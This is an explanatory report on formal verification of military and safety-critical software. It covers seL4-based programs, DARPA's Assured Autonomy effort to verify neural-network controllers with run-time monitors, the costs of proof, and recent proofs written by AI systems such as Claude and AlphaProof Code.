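A proof depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does. The clamp's proof begins with the case x < lo because the code checks that case first. If an engineer reorders the code to check x > hi first, the output stays the same for every valid input, but the old proof's steps no longer match the program. A tool can redo the clamp's three cases instantly, but people have written long proofs for kernels by hand, and a specialist may have to repair them after each change.

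Small differences in what a client wants can also greatly change the cost. Galois proved part of a cryptographic library for Amazon twice, first for a fixed set of key sizes and then for keys of any size. The proofs looked very similar, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. A few difficult lines of code often account for most of the work, and Galois finds it hard to tell in advance which lines those are. A program office that has to request its budget ahead of time cannot easily plan for the cost.

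Some proofs can be designed to survive changes to the code. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill describe earlier proofs for Amazon's s2n library, which secures internet connections. These proofs rerun automatically whenever someone changes the code, and they often succeed without repair. The three consider this necessary for adoption in production.

PROVERS is trying to make such proofs routine in defense. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the program lasts 42 months and includes a red team and a separate research center to measure results. INSPECTA, the Collins-led project within it, covers the whole path from requirements to a running system:

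1. Engineers attach contracts to a model of the system, and AGREE, the contract checker from HACMS, runs each time someone saves a new version.
2. They write components in Rust, a memory-safe language, and a tool called Verus checks the code against its contracts.
3. HAMR generates the code that connects the components on seL4.

Proofcraft, a company founded by some of seL4's creators, is separating the parts of the kernel's proof that apply to every processor from those specific to one design. Supporting a new chip should then take much less expert work.

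The planned military application is the Army's Launched Effects, a family of small drones launched from tubes on other vehicles and aircraft. The published measurements come from a more modest example, the infant incubator controls in an FAA handbook. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI assistant for INSPECTA, given rules extracted from earlier successes, turned 37 pages of English requirements into more than 40 contracts, and the finished application passed its formal checks. Without these rules, a general-purpose coding model worked for 33 minutes without completing a block of contracts. As of May 2026, the team had not yet extended the assistant to Rust components on seL4, which the drone's software would need.

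### Approval that gives no credit for proof

Proofs could save a lot of time. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) puts the testing in a typical software upgrade for an older weapon at 12 to 18 months. If proofs replaced some of these tests, a program office would have a reason besides security to want them. But if the official who authorizes the system asks for the same tests anyway, the proof only adds expense.

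The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, will apply in full from December 2027 to hardware and software sold in the EU. Products that follow an official standard will count as compliant. June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, told the seL4 Summit that the draft standard for operating systems did not originally mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that its proof had already ruled out. The drafters have since accepted her proposals to add proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality to the standard's list of security measures. She has a commercial interest in the change, but her complaint about duplicated evidence is reasonable.

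DARPA's program for this problem, Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), develops tools that collect evidence about software, organize it into an assurance argument, and help certifiers judge whether the risk is acceptable. These tools can make proof easier to submit, but only the services can decide to accept it in place of something else. In 2025, Fisher still listed fast approval based on such evidence as one of DARPA's goals.

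In 2026, Shull proposed a ladder of deliverables that a contract could specify:

| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | A description of every valid input at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

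The lower levels would address Galois's complaint about timing, because a program would get something useful before anyone attempted a large proof. But unless programs have to reach a particular level, suppliers may stay near the lowest one, as they did with the Orange Book. DARPA requested ideas on such levels in its *RFI* (2026), and companies had until June 12, 2026 to respond.

Contractors may welcome a requirement to use the tools. Shull reports that every chief technology officer who took part in a series of roundtables in 2024 and 2025 supported stronger standards for cyber resilience. A company that pays for proof on its own may have to charge more than its rivals, while a common standard raises everyone's costs. But regulators hesitate to require a technique that few people are trained to use, and companies hesitate to train people until it is required. The organizers of the seL4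 Summit called this a deadlock and held a panel on how to break it.

### The claim that 80 to 90% of vulnerabilities would disappear

Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they do not explain how DARPA arrived at it. The estimate is most likely based on older figures about parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form a program can use. Attackers often exploit parsers with malformed files or messages.

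In *Research talk* (Bratus), the manager of DARPA's SafeDocs program attributed 80% of software vulnerabilities to incorrect validation of input, an estimate he credited to DARPA and MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the main public catalog of vulnerabilities. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) likewise links roughly 80% of the catalog to parsing. In DARPA's *SafeDocs* (2025), 80% is instead the share of vulnerabilities in how programs take in data that the agency promises to eliminate.

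Even if all these figures are right, verified parsers would remove 80% of 80%, or 64%, of all vulnerabilities. To reach 80 to 90%, DARPA's other tools would have to remove between 44% and 72% of the rest. This may be possible with memory-safe languages and isolation, but nobody has shown it for military systems. *Parsers* (Wallach, 2025), a talk by a DARPA program manager, is also cautious about the starting figure, limiting it to hand-written parsers in C and C++ and adding the word "allegedly".

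The public catalog may also be a poor guide to vulnerabilities in weapons. Cofer quotes the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, on tests in which attackers took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools. They succeeded partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications, and a correct parser does not protect against weak passwords. Because an intruder may need only one vulnerability, removing a given percentage of them does not necessarily reduce risk by the same percentage.

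SafeDocs's own results are more solid. Its researchers found more than 100 ambiguities in the 984-page PDF standard. Two programs can interpret an ambiguous file differently, which may let an attacker get malicious content past a virus scanner. The researchers submitted corrections to the standard and found more than 600 problems in leading PDF software. They also helped produce the first open, machine-readable definition of the format's objects, which is necessary for proving a PDF parser correct.

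### The Capstone and the Accelerator

Above all, managers lack evidence about cost. In 2025 the Pentagon's acquisition office assessed a product developed with formal methods and identified benefits to cost, quality and schedule, but Shull gives no figures. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency* acknowledges that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and need more investment at the start, but argues that later savings make up for it.

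In the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, DARPA and a military service jointly pay to apply the tools to a weapon already in use. They record how much the tools improve security, what they cost, how long they take to apply, and how much expertise they require. Each project lasts about 24 months, and the results will go into a guide for other programs.

The first project, announced in June 2025, concerns the MQ-9 Reaper drone, made by General Atomics. The Air Force chose the Reaper because its technology and the organization around it posed fewer obstacles than those of other candidates. That makes success more likely, but a success would also be weaker evidence about harder programs. Oren Edwards, the chief engineer of the Air Force division responsible for the drone, agrees with Shull about cost and called the belief that such projects need massive investment a "misperception".

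When DARPA announced the Reaper project, it was also working on other projects with the Navy, the Army and NASA. The Army was considering an entire line of equipment instead of a single vehicle or aircraft.

The Accelerator funds smaller projects in which a tool developer works with a defense contractor. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes 18-month projects that begin with a red-team attack on the existing system. The developer then applies its tool, and the project ends with a second assessment of the effect and the effort involved. As with HACMS, this before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of the proofs from that of the other improvements.

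In May 2026 the guide was still among Shull's next steps, and he expected the Capstones to continue until 2028. He was also asking companies how the government should write requirements for such an upgrade and how it would know whether the work had succeeded.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reported in September that the Air Force had lost dozens of Reapers in the war with Iran and wanted a cheaper successor much sooner than planned. The benefits of proof tend to accumulate over many revisions, as at Airbus, so a drone that will be replaced sooner has less to gain, though the guide could still help its successor.

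### Who uses and pays for seL4

seL4, the kernel used in HACMS, lost its original public funding. NICTA, the Australian center where researchers had verified it, became part of the national science agency, CSIRO, in 2015 after the government decided to stop funding it separately. In 2021 CSIRO disbanded the seL4 group as it shifted to other priorities, including AI. Part of the group continued at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and others founded Proofcraft.

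DARPA now supports both through INSPECTA. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began studying the kernel in 2016, has also invested in it, and has built products and systems that use it.

Much of the other military work is still experimental. Abstracts for the seL4 Summit describe satellite software from an Air Force laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police can throw into a building, and early prototypes for the Army's unmanned ground vehicles.

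Commercial users include the Chinese carmaker NIO, which has built part of its vehicle operating system on seL4, and Kry10, which sells an operating system based on it. The engineering company ABB has evaluated seL4 for equipment that protects power and transport networks. ABB wants to update less critical software without recertifying the safety functions on the same computer, and strong isolation could make that possible.

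The market for software that isolates programs from one another is far larger than the market for software that has been proved correct. The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE counts more than 275 million cars that use QNX, a commercial microkernel that also provides isolation. QNX has safety certificates but no proof comparable to seL4's, and carmakers have found the certificates sufficient.

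## Assured Autonomy and the attempt to verify learned components

Engineers can stop a neural network from corrupting other software by running it on seL4 or QNX. But isolation is not enough for a network that steers a vehicle, because the messages it is allowed to send control the vehicle's movement. Engineers would also have to specify and check the network itself, as they did with the trusted code in HACMS.

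The clamp has a contract because an engineer knew the rule before writing the code, but nobody writes down the rules inside a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples well, so the same training code produces different networks from pictures taken in the morning and pictures taken in the afternoon. Engineers could prove that the finished program multiplies and adds correctly, but it would still compute a course off the runway if the weights were bad.

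DARPA took up the problem in 2017 with its Assured Autonomy program. The program's manager, Neema, compared two braking systems in *Assured Autonomy* (2017). Engineers can provide good evidence that a system is safe if its computer only passes the driver's pedal movements to the brakes, but not if the computer also decides when to brake, using a camera, a trained network and a controller that learns how the car responds. Neema cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving and 500 years.

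### Evidence that holds only under conditions

On its web page for the Assured Autonomy program, DARPA calls the goal continual assurance. Engineers provide provisional evidence of safety when they design the system, and that evidence remains open to revision for as long as the system operates.

An aircraft might steer along a taxiway using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. Engineers might prove that the aircraft stays near the centerline as long as the estimate is accurate to within half a meter, then test the network's accuracy on images taken in clear weather. Neema calls such results conditional evidence because they support the safety claim only while the conditions hold. During operation, monitors check the conditions, for example by comparing new images with the training data, and guards intervene when a condition fails.

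The program also called for a dynamic assurance case, which a computer re-evaluates while the vehicle is running. If fog comes in, tests done in clear weather no longer support the safety claim, and the vehicle should slow down or stop. In HACMS, Resolute rechecked the assurance case when engineers changed the design, but a dynamic case can change during a single trip. Re-evaluating the case during operation fits badly with certification. Collins Aerospace, which joined the program with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, notes that civil authorities expect developers to specify and verify a component's behavior completely before it operates.

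Neema gave some targets as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed to describe the system's state | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, as a share of the 2017 number | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

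He put the number of physical trials in 2017 at 10,000 to 100,000, so meeting the last target would have reduced it to between 10 and 100. The three phases were to last four years, from 2018 to 2022.

### Proving a property of a trained network

Some of the design-time evidence was to come from proofs about the networks themselves. A verifier treats the trained network as a fixed function f and tries to prove that

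for every x in region X, f(x) lies in Y.

X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The engineer has to specify only which outputs are acceptable, not how the network should compute them. The verifier either proves that every input in X produces an output in Y, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their verifier with a network that has just two hidden units. Suppose its input x is an aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters, with negative numbers for positions to the left:

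h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the distance from the line on either side. An engineer wants to prove that whenever x is between −1 and 1, y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, a form of bound propagation, passes ranges through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1. Their sum is therefore between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation allows both units to reach 1 at once, which would require the aircraft to be on both sides of the line.

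Splitting into cases solves this. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Within each case every unit is either on or off, so the network reduces to linear arithmetic.

A better kind of bound avoids the split. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never more than (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

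y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel because the bounds record how each unit depends on the input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, which are sets of values that preserve this dependence similarly. The bound is still loose in places. For example, at x = 0 it allows an output of 1, but the true output is 0.

### Why larger networks are harder

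Each ReLU unit in a network is either active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

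Verifiers can usually skip most of the cases. If the bounds show that a unit's sum is positive throughout region X, the unit is always on and needs no split. Verifiers only need to split on units that could be either on or off, and splitting on one often determines the state of others.

But the bounds get looser as they pass through more layers. Each undecided unit adds error, so the next layer receives ranges that are too wide, which leaves more of its units undecided. In the small example, passing ranges through the network made the result twice as wide as it should have been. Ten layers that each doubled the width would make it about 1,000 times too wide. A larger region X also leaves more units undecided.

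*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an extreme example from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers set by training). The researchers tried to certify that observations about parts of the model's first layer would still hold after tiny changes to the input. Simple ranges could certify this in 8.5% of cases. CROWN, a method based on straight-line bounds like the ones above, could do so in only 0.2%, although it beats simple ranges on small models. The researchers' own method did much better on the first two layers.

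### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

The best-known early subject for these methods was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turn instructions to unmanned aircraft. Its logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not have fit on certified avionics hardware. Developers trained 45 networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and it scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn in either direction. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented.

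The system's developers had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good enough score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
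| Never "clear of conflict" in two situations with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | No answer | – |
| After a weak left turn, only "clear of conflict" or another weak left if the aircraft are far apart vertically | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

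The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the first property, Reluplex split into cases about 1.5 million times, a tiny fraction of the possible number. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could have affected its proofs.

Reluplex appeared before Assured Autonomy began, and its paper lists a grant from Intel. DARPA built on an existing technique, as it had with seL4.

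Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but an encounter involves many. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of these decisions among the main difficulties. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) addressed this by combining bounds on a network's advice with a calculation of every way an encounter could then unfold. This proved that networks modeled on ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, were safe if the aircraft moved within assumed limits. With looser limits, some encounters could become unsafe.

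Formal verification also revealed a fault in a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Cofer (2023) reports that the verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

### The 2026 verification competition

ACAS Xu is now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in the latest annual contest solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, mostly within a few seconds each. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, since all three ran on graphics processors. The contest has also broadened, from 25 sets of problems in 2025 to 30 in 2026 (the 2025 figure is from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The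 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerned slight changes to a single picture, in some cases to just one pixel. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. These are image networks related in design to language models, and they use more complicated operations than ReLU. The team that set these problems had also removed the easy ones.

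Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. This may be a real advance, but the team had also removed problems with known counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the winner gave one. When a tool reports a counterexample, it has to supply the input, and the organizers can check it by running the network. They have no such check when a tool reports that no counterexample exists. One of the organizers' longer-term goals is to require proofs that a separate program could verify.

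Networks trained to be easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Six such networks supplied some of the contest's problems. One of them classified 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% would stay correctly classified under small changes to every pixel. Across all six networks, about 5% of 60,000 such problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

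### When a proved network misreads the scene

Properties of image networks usually concern local robustness. If x is a picture and x′ is any picture in which no pixel value differs from x by more than δ, then

class(x′) = class(x).

Robustness can hold even when class(x) is wrong. If a network mistakes a truck for open road, a proof of robustness shows that the network will make the same mistake for every nearly identical picture.

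ACAS Xu was easier to specify because its inputs were physical quantities such as distance and speed. Boeing's TaxiNet, the taxiing network used in Assured Autonomy, takes a camera image as input. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading angle. There is no formula for the set of images taken one meter left of the centerline, so an engineer has no region X over which to prove the estimate accurate.

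One set of competition problems works around this by attaching a second network that generates runway pictures. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a steering command. With only four inputs, it is much easier to analyze, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the result covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it provides no evidence about snow if the generator never produces snowy pictures.

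Engineers can use simulation to search for failures without mathematically defining which images are valid inputs. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) automatically varied the conditions in a flight simulator. Under some conditions, Boeing's experimental system steered the aircraft far from the centerline or off the runway. The search also produced data for retraining the network, but like any testing, it could not show that no other failures remained.

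### Handing control to a simpler controller

Nobody could prove that TaxiNet would read every scene correctly, so the engineers also tried to limit the damage from its mistakes. Their approach, run-time assurance, combines the learned controller with a simple backup and a monitor that switches control between them.

Let S be the set of situations from which the backup can always keep the vehicle safe. Engineers have to prove two things:

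1. Starting anywhere in S, the backup keeps the vehicle safe.
2. The monitor hands over control before the vehicle can leave S, whatever the learned controller does.

If both hold, the vehicle is safe without any proof about the network. The argument for isolation in HACMS was similar, because the kernel's theorem held for any program in the camera partition. But this argument depends on measurements of the outside world rather than on access rights inside a computer.

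*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer 2020) describes the version that Collins built around TaxiNet. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without machine learning. One uses GPS, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up measured accelerations. A separate monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. A selector chooses the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. It then used AGREE and Resolute, the tools from HACMS, to check the contracts between components and build the assurance case.

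The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because stopping takes time. Suppose the limit is 2 meters from the centerline, as in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). Let c be the estimated distance from the line, e the largest possible error in that estimate, v the speed, a the braking rate and θ the angle at which the aircraft is drifting away from the line. If it brakes in a straight line, it stays within the limit when

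c + e + (v² / 2a) × sin θ < 2.

At 10 meters per second, with braking of 2 meters per second squared, the aircraft needs 25 meters to stop. If it is drifting at 3 degrees, it moves 1.3 meters sideways in that distance. With c = 0.5 and e = 0.3, the total is 2.1 meters, so the monitor should already have intervened. At half the speed, the total is only 1.1 meters. An order to slow down is therefore useful, because it gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and may avoid an unnecessary stop on a runway, which can itself be dangerous.

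To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning pictures, steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon pictures, steered it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These tests show that the system can cope with a known weakness, but an unexpected one might also affect the monitors.

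Cofer asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. A taxiing aircraft is a favorable case, because GPS can check its position and it can usually stop. A car that must recognize pedestrians has no equally simple independent check, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Collins later demonstrated the approach in flight with a neural collision-avoidance system, which Cofer describes in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*.

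### Demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports the results of the 18-month first phase. Boeing tried the taxiing tools in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. The aircraft detected an obstacle in its path and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or corrupted its images, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

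Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt's tools covered the learned component's development from data collection to training and verification. DARPA reports that the vehicle needed much less time and energy than before and combined several missions into one, but gives no figures.

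The Army's demonstration used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle of the same type it later used to try DARPA's patching tools. HRL Laboratories built a system that separated laser measurements of the ground from all others so the vehicle could find and avoid obstacles. The system came with computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model of the learned component, and a monitor measured how far the real vehicle departed from that model. HRL also used its tools to predict unsafe situations, then confirmed them in simulation.

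These results are weaker than those from the HACMS helicopter. DARPA's account does not describe a red team given weeks to defeat the monitors, and it includes no failure rates or results for the targets Neema had set. A better navigation system could explain the underwater vehicle's savings without any contribution from the assurance tools. Neema said that important work remained before the technologies could be candidates for real-world use.

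### What the program delivered

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later summary, lists tools, workshops, publications, international collaborations and the neural-network verification competition. The program released its tools through a research website and also planned to release them through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The summary mentions no weapon or vehicle in service that used them. In May 2022, the tools were still expected to be included in commercial and defense design products, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E).

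Certification credit for monitors was also still a hope. Cofer pointed to ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for keeping the behavior of complex functions on unmanned aircraft within safe limits. The aim was to persuade the FAA that a suitable monitor was enough, so that developers could change the function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This would help developers of learned components, who may want to retrain them often. But the program's listed results include no approval on this basis.

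Even people close to the work were cautious about verifying the networks themselves. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu, who worked at NASA, a NASA contractor and Boeing, described the techniques as "in their infancy" and often able to give only fairly weak guarantees. They favored monitoring during operation.

The competition has continued since the program ended and gives researchers a common measure of progress. In 2026, 13 tools competed, and second place went to one that two researchers had built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. The organizers acknowledge research funding from the Air Force and a later DARPA program, and two companies paid for the computing.

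## What a proof costs and how AI has changed the price

The main obstacle to proof has been labor for ordinary software, because few people could write the proofs and a large one took years, whereas for neural networks it is computing time. Most published prices are based on one project, the verification of the seL4 kernel. They differ by a factor of three, mainly because they include different things.

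### What seL4 cost

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, of which about 12 went into the kernel's own proof. Most of the rest went into tools, reusable libraries and a mathematical model of the C language, and some went into exploratory work that the team never used. The finished proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of C. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs of the CompCert compiler at eight times the length of the compiler.

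Two later accounts come from people who had an interest in low cost figures. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, who wrote *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), worked for NICTA and for General Dynamics, a defense contractor that planned to use seL4 in products. Heiser published the other, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on his own blog, microkerneldude.

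| Cost per line of code | What it covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | All 25 person-years | Klein |
| Under $350 | The 12 person-years on the kernel's proof | Klein |
| About $230 | A projected repeat by the same team, with the tools already built | Klein |
| $440 | $362 for the proof of correctness, $78 for the security proofs | Potts and colleagues |
| $200–400 | Critical code in general, as of 2014 | Potts and colleagues |
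| Under $400 | Designing, writing and proving the kernel, without the tools | microkerneldude |
| About $1,000 | Designing, writing, testing and certifying another company's high-assurance kernel | microkerneldude |

The $230 figure is optimistic because it is near the low end of the range implied by Klein's estimate. Klein expected a repeat to take ten person-years, or perhaps eight, which would come to about $280 or $224 a line at the project's cost per person-year. It is also unclear what the middle figures cover. Potts and colleagues describe the $362 as the cost of the proof, but Heiser includes the design and the code in what seems to be the same total, so the proof alone may have cost less.

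The seL4 researchers often compare these figures with the $1,000 that Green Hills, the maker of a competing kernel, estimated for its own product. Klein and Potts both use $1,000 as the going rate for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, which does not require a proof of the code. The comparison depends on one vendor's round estimate, and Klein concedes that it is not entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification and the Common Criteria deal mostly with security.

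Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that a similar university team had built a few years earlier, is a better comparison. Heiser estimates that seL4 cost only two to three times as much, not counting the later cost of finding Pistachio's bugs. Proof therefore seems to have doubled or tripled the price of a carefully written kernel. On LOCK, where the proofs covered the design but not the code, formal work had added 58% to the cost of the critical software.

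### Why HACMS isolated most of the helicopter's software

At $200 to $400 a line, a 10,000-line kernel costs $2 million to $4 million. Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines, so proving all of it at the same rate would have cost $17 million to $35 million. The Air Team's entire contract, known as SMACCM, was worth $18 million, and it also had to pay for design tools, a new autopilot for the quadcopter and fitting everything into the helicopter.

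Even $35 million may be far too low. Heiser writes that proof effort grows roughly with the square of code size. The mission software was 8.7 times as long as a 10,000-line kernel, so by this rule its proof would take about 76 times the effort and cost $150 million to $300 million. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that no part of the software can be proved separately. Klein expected applications to be easier to prove than kernels, which are unusually hard to divide into parts that can be proved separately. But the mission software ran as a single application, and engineers would have had to divide it first.

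Isolation avoids most of the expense. Klein's example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks and must never let information pass between them. Routing the traffic and running the web page on which the user picks a network both need a lot of software, so the designers gave these jobs to copies of Linux, each about a million lines long. A trusted component of about 2,000 lines runs beside them on seL4. When the user switches networks, this component destroys the Linux copy that handled the old network, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy that can reach only the new network. If the kernel enforces the boundaries, only the small component needs a proof. At $200 to $400 a line, that proof would cost $400,000 to $800,000, while a proof of one copy of Linux would cost $200 million to $400 million even without the square rule.

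The seL4 group also tried to reduce the effort of proof by changing the programming language. Its compiler for a restricted language called Cogent produces C code with a proof that the C matches the Cogent program, so people only have to reason about the simpler Cogent program. Verifying two file system operations this way took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the two operations totaled only 500 lines, and the group's Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as ones written directly in C.

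### Proofs written by AI

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves many properties automatically but sometimes needs hints, written as annotations that most programmers do not know how to write. By June 2025, Dafny's developers had proposed a tool that gives a language model the fairly modest job of suggesting these hints.

Sixteen months later, Anthropic and a company called Theorem had the model Claude write whole proofs about existing software. They began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries, so somebody had already chosen the entry points through which hostile data might arrive. Anthropic and Theorem converted each test into a specification that covers every input up to a certain size:

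for every input b smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally when it runs on b.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks written into the code). Claude proved normal exit for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

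The proofs came to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). At the rate people proved seL4, 180 million lines would have taken nearly 11,000 person-years, although people would have looked for shorter proofs. If a program could crash, someone had to repair it before a proof was possible. Claude found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used parser libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

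The method gets around one of the problems BAE's engineers ran into, since a team without documented requirements may well have tests. But the property is weak, because a clamp that always returned its lower limit would never crash and so would pass. Anthropic and Theorem also tried stronger specifications on a few programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The team still had to check whether the description was right, so it ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

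In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to prove much more specific properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people guide one AI agent as it writes the specification, and other agents then look for proofs without help. The proofs cover the handshake that gives two users their first shared keys and the "ratchet" that keeps replacing those keys. They show, among other things, that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages and that later messages become safe again after a theft.

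Cryptographers had proved such properties of protocols on paper before, but a programming mistake can make an implementation of a sound protocol insecure. Chaudhuri and colleagues call theirs the first proofs to connect these guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The proofs apply to Arm machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents analyzed a small program built from libsignal that handles conversations between two people, not the whole library.

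Proof length used to be a fair measure of labor, but it no longer is. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced over three million lines for the Signal proofs, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million. For the Anthropic project, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion lines of Rocq instead of 180 million. The difference matters little to a buyer when no person has to write or read the lines.

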